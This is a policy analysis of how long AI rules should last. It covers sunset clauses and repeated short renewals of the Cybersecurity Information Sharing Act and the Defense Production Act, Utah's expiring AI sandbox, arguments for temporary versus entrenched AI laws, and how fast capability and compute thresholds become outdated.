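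Nobody can ratify or formally leave an understanding like this, and the two governments could later disagree honestly about what it covered. Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in November 2024, to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they put that one in writing. The new understanding could still last if both militaries see an advantage in it. The most durable result may be the regular AI dialogue with China and the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States announced after a summit in September. Officials could keep using them under later leaders if they found them useful.

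At a UN arms conference in Geneva on November 21, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

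| Commitment | Stage reached | What a later government must do to abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China understandings | Spoken, with no agreed text on military AI | Nothing |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Decision to draft them | Refuse to accept the text |
| Framework Convention, United States | Signed | Leave it unratified |
| Framework Convention, EU | Ratified, but not in force | Give formal notice |

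The experts in Geneva have two years, until November 2028, to draw up their text. The next US presidential election is that same month, so unless they finish early, Trump's successor will probably decide whether the United States signs. If the rules take the form of a treaty, that president will also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which voters will have partly replaced by then.

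## Should AI rules expire, or be hard to reverse?

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, whereas treaties and statutes normally continue until someone ends them. Two American laws that matter for AI, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and the Defense Production Act, are due to expire on December 11, 2026, and Utah's AI Policy Act in July 2027. Some scholars think legislators should normally respond to new risks with temporary laws. Others would rather make the most important rules hard for a later majority to repeal.

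### Why legislators accept an expiry date

A sunset clause can win the votes of legislators who doubt a bill but would tolerate it for a few years. In 1994, for example, supporters of a federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons accepted a ten-year limit to get the ban through Congress. It expired in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote for repeal.

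An expiry date can also force legislators to review a law they might otherwise ignore. Freitas-Groff's study of state referendums suggests that many laws last because people stop paying attention to them. Expiry also limits the damage from a mistake, since a bad rule will end even if nobody campaigns against it.

Legislators can later remove an expiry date. The Patriot Act of 2001 set one for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

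### A law that nearly everyone wanted to renew

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies send technical details of cyberattacks to the government and to one another. It protects them from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits, and exempts what they share from disclosure laws. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown.

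Congress revived the act on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again until February 3, when a funding law extended it to September 30, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reauthorized through September 2026*. A stopgap funding act signed in early September extended it a third time, to December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* lists it among dozens of expiring programs that the same bill extended.

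Hardly anyone wanted the act to end. A House committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035, and the Trump administration's cyber officials asked for a straightforward extension. In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version of the annual defense bill includes that extension, but the Senate version does not.

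The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He will support a long renewal only if it also bans federal pressure on social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul could never have repealed the act alone, but the expiry date let him block its long-term renewal, because supporters needed new legislation and his committee handles the subject. As Bracy reported after the midterms, Democrats will hold the committee chairs from January, which could end the stalemate.

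The lapses seem to have done limited harm. Companies kept sharing information in the fall of 2025 but had to reassess their legal risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining in. Existing members already had their systems and agreements, and everyone had reason to expect a renewal. A longer lapse, or one that looked final, could have done much more damage.

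The expiry date also failed to make Congress review the act, as such dates are supposed to do. The act does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Daniel would like it to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Congress has moved the date three times without updating the act's definitions. The draft Great American AI Act would have renewed the act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but that bill has stalled too.

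### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date since Congress passed it in 1950. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). That is about once every 17 months. The defense act of December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026, and the stopgap act then extended it to December 11. A pending House bill would add five years, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

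The sunset clause in the Defense Production Act has removed some powers that Congress no longer wanted. Only three of the law's original seven titles remain. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let the government's Korean War emergency powers over wages, labor disputes and consumer loans expire. It might have been harder to find the votes to repeal them.

The clause has also ended powers that Congress did want. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the whole Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. Congress had exempted a few sections from expiry. One protects companies from liability when they put government orders ahead of other customers', according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. Contracts already made under the act also remained valid.

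The section that lets the government demand information from companies is not exempt, and Biden's reporting rules for AI developers relied on it. Even if Trump had never revoked the rules, the government would have had no authority under the act to demand new reports for about six weeks in the fall of 2025.

### Utah's experiment

Utah's AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was originally due to expire a year later. The expiring chapter sets up a state AI office and a "learning laboratory", which studies how AI should be regulated. Through the laboratory, a company can test a product under relaxed rules for up to 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions. The company must have safeguards and accept audits, and the office can end its agreement with the company at any time. Every November the office reports its findings to a legislative committee and recommends changes to the law,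 according to the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* in the Utah Code.

The original one-year limit left almost no time to learn from agreements that could last a year. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to July 1, 2027. In the same session, legislators narrowed a related duty on nurses, accountants and other licensed professionals to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The duty now applies only when someone asks directly or the interaction is "high-risk", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Legislators changed the office's work again in 2026, but the summary of that year's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* does not mention the expiry date. They have one more regular session, starting in January, to extend the act before it expires.

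Utah's version is closer than either federal act to what supporters of temporary laws have in mind, because someone has to gather evidence before the deadline and the part that expires is mostly an experiment.

### The argument for temporary AI laws

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues for a presumption in favor of temporary laws when legislators respond to newly recognized risks. A temporary law lets them adopt a rule on weak evidence, watch what happens and decide again with better information. It is easier to pass than a permanent law because the stakes are lower, but its supporters must win support for it again at each renewal.

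*Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (Ranchordás, 2014) describes experimental laws, which apply for a limited time, often to only some people or places, so that officials can compare the results with what happens elsewhere. An experimental law is stricter than a law that simply expires, because it also needs a stated aim and an evaluation at the end.

Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

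1. Legislators do not yet know which AI rules work.
2. They will know more in a few years.
3. AI changes so quickly that a suitable rule will soon become unsuitable.
4. Without a deadline, legislators will probably leave an outdated rule alone.
5. Letting a good rule lapse by accident does less harm than keeping a bad one.

If all five are true, AI rules should expire unless legislators renew them. Several recent proposals are at least partly consistent with this. The Great American AI Act would have limited its preemption of state laws to three years. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in 2025, would let companies obtain renewable two-year waivers from federal rules. Daniel wants a medium-length extension of the information-sharing act to give Congress time to rewrite it for AI.

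The first and third premises are hard to dispute. The second is true only if somebody collects the evidence, and the companies hold most of it. A temporary reporting duty would help legislators learn, but when it expired they would lose their source of information just as they had to decide what to do next.

The fourth premise fits obscure laws better than prominent ones. Colorado's legislators revisited their AI act repeatedly even though it had no expiry date, while lawmakers facing the information-sharing act's deadlines have done little more than extend them.

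The fifth premise matters most, and whether it holds depends on the rule. If a rule against biased hiring software lapses for six weeks, some applicants may suffer, but a court or a later law may still help them. If a duty to secure a dangerous model lapses and somebody steals the model, renewing the duty will not undo the theft.

### What renewal costs

A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to win votes to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win votes to repeal it. Suppose an AI law has to be renewed every two years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing on time. The law needs four renewals to last ten years without a gap, and the chance of getting all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a good record doesn't make the next renewal easier. But it shows how repeated renewal votes can cause even a law with strong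 support to lapse.

Renewals also favor people who can afford to lobby every time. Kysar (2006) argues in *The Sun Also Rises* that temporary tax provisions let legislators repeatedly collect donations and attention from the same interest groups. The information-sharing act benefits companies, so 35 business groups asked for its renewal. A duty to test AI models would benefit the public, whose members are unlikely to organize every two years, while developers would certainly keep track of when the duty expires.

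An expiry date also gives companies less reason to invest in compliance, the problem that Maltzman and Shipan describe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the recent lapses and short renewals make it hard for companies to make long-term plans for lawful information sharing. The problem could be worse for a rule that imposes a duty, because companies will lobby to keep a legal protection but may wait for an expensive duty to expire.

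Very short renewals have most of these drawbacks, and legislators learn little from them. The November 2025 renewal lasted only about eleven weeks, which gave Congress little time to study how information sharing was working. If legislators want an expiry date, it should probably come several years after the duties begin, with an evaluation due about a year before expiry. Several years is far too long, though, for technical details that change quickly.

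### How much can AI change in one legislative term?

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported in November that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend held, the length would double about 6.7 times during a two-year Congress, growing roughly a hundredfold.

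METR found that public models could reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. A hundredfold increase would take them to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The trend may not hold that long. In March 2025, METR estimated a slower rate, with a doubling about every seven months, so the table includes that rate too.

| Period | Growth if the length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
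|---|---|---|
| One year between reviews | 10 times | 3 times |
| The EU's 16-month delay to its main high-risk duties | 22 times | 5 times |
| A two-year Congress | 100 times | 11 times |
| The Great American AI Act's three-year limit on state laws | 1,000 times | 35 times |

These figures measure the length of the tasks a model can do, and METR's tasks mostly concern software. A model that can do tasks a hundred times longer is not a hundred times more likely to cause a disaster. But even at the slower rate, the models at the end of a Congress would be very different from the ones its members heard about in their first hearings.

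Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly as training becomes more efficient. Biden's order, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models to cover. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the requirement would have fallen about 25-fold in the 37 months since October 2023, and a developer could now use about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, to get the performance that then took 10²⁶.

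A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing power gets cheaper, ordinary companies may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train models that are far behind the leading ones. A rule meant for a handful of developers would then burden many others without making anyone much safer.

The same speed weakens the case for waiting until legislators know more. By the time they had studied the models of 2026, developers would be selling those of 2028, and METR warns in its title that abilities are becoming harder to measure. Some lessons would still last, but legislators can learn them only if some rules are in force. These include whether companies report incidents on time, whether auditors catch false claims and whether a regulator can hire good staff.

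### Should later majorities be free to change the rules?

Thomas Jefferson argued that laws should expire in a September 1789 letter to James Madison, on the grounds that one generation has no right to bind the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He thought a power of repeal was not enough, because factions, bribery and other obstacles could stop a majority from using it. Madison replied in February 1790 that regular expiry would cause dangerous gaps and struggles and discourage investment. He suggested treating a law that nobody repeals as one that people accept.

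What happened to the information-sharing act supports Madison's worries. But Jefferson was right that an unrepealed law may lack majority support, since a minority in the Senate can often block its repeal.

Some mistakes with AI may be permanent, which gives people who want to entrench AI safety rules a stronger argument than the general wish to protect good laws. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no later legislature can recall every copy. By contrast, if an entrenched rule is too strict, the public loses some benefits until legislators gather enough votes to loosen it. On this view, dropping a safety rule should require broader agreement than keeping it.

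That argument assumes today's legislators can identify the right rule, which is doubtful when they know so little. An entrenched rule could also block research that would make AI safer. And an industry with a friendly majority in the legislature could entrench weak rules instead of strict ones.

As a partial answer, McGinnis and Rappaport (2003) suggest in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that a legislature should be able to require a supermajority for repeal only if the law itself passed by that supermajority. This would stop a narrow majority from making its own policy harder to repeal. South Korea's AI act, which passed by 260 votes to one, would easily have qualified, but few American AI laws that impose serious duties on developers would.

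Permanent preemption is a less obvious way to entrench a policy. Suppose Congress bars the states from regulating AI development and imposes no federal duties. Voters in California or New York could then elect legislators who want safety rules, but those legislators could not pass them. Restoring their power would take a new act of Congress, which 41 senators could normally block indefinitely.

Businesses have a reasonable argument for lasting preemption. They have to plan, and one national rule costs less to follow than many state ones. That argument is much stronger when federal law imposes real duties. The worst combination would be permanent preemption with federal duties that expire, because if Congress failed to renew the duties, neither federal nor state rules would apply. If Congress overrides state laws, the preemption should end no later than the duties that replace them.

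A time limit on preemption is still only a modest protection. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. By then an industry and its customers were used to the ban, and few members of Congress wanted to vote for a new tax.

### Permanent duties with thresholds that change

Legislators can make an AI law's basic duties and its regulator permanent, and require the regulator to revise the technical details on a schedule. For example, a duty to report a stolen model should still make sense in ten years, but the number of training operations above which the duty applies may be outdated in two.

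| Part of an AI law | How long it should last | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to test, keep records and report incidents | Permanently | An accidental lapse would cut off the evidence for later decisions |
| The regulator and its right to information | Permanently | Staff and expertise take years to build |
| Thresholds and lists of required tests | Until the next scheduled revision | They become outdated fastest |
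| Orders to halt a model | Weeks or months | Officials should have to justify them again |
| Waivers for experiments | Until an evaluation | The purpose is to learn |
| Preemption of state law | No longer than the federal duties | Otherwise nobody may be able to regulate |

Europe's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can change that threshold through a delegated act. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it won't lapse just because legislators are too busy to renew it.

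California's SB 53 has a weaker version. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the legislature must pass a law to adopt them.

Regulators miss deadlines too. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set a standard for lead in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, after campaigners had sued to enforce the review requirement. The standard was too weak for much of that time, but it stayed in force. If it had contained a sunset clause, it could have expired while the agency neglected to review it.

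Even five years between revisions would be far too long for an AI threshold, let alone thirty. Yearly revision looks more realistic, although if a regulator needs six months to write and finalize a rule, its evidence would be old by the time it finished. Legislators could add a default, such as a compute threshold that falls eightfold every two years unless the regulator chooses another figure, which would match a halving every eight months. They would need to combine the threshold with a test of revenue or spending, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do for their heaviest duties, or the rule would soon cover small developers.

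A threshold based on what a model can do would go out of date more slowly than one based on computing power. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous however little computing power its training took. But regulators need reliable tests to apply a capability threshold, and a developer would have to test the model before anyone knew whether the duties applied. A compute threshold is cruder but easier to check in advance, so a regulator will probably need both.

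A regulator who can revise thresholds can also weaken the law. After *Slaughter*, a US president can dismiss a regulator who refuses to raise a threshold so high that it covers nobody. Legislators can limit this by fixing a range in the statute, requiring published reasons and letting outsiders challenge a change in court. A narrow range protects the rule from a hostile president, but it increases the chance that the right threshold will soon lie outside it. Legislators would then have to change the range through the slow process that scheduled revision was meant to avoid.
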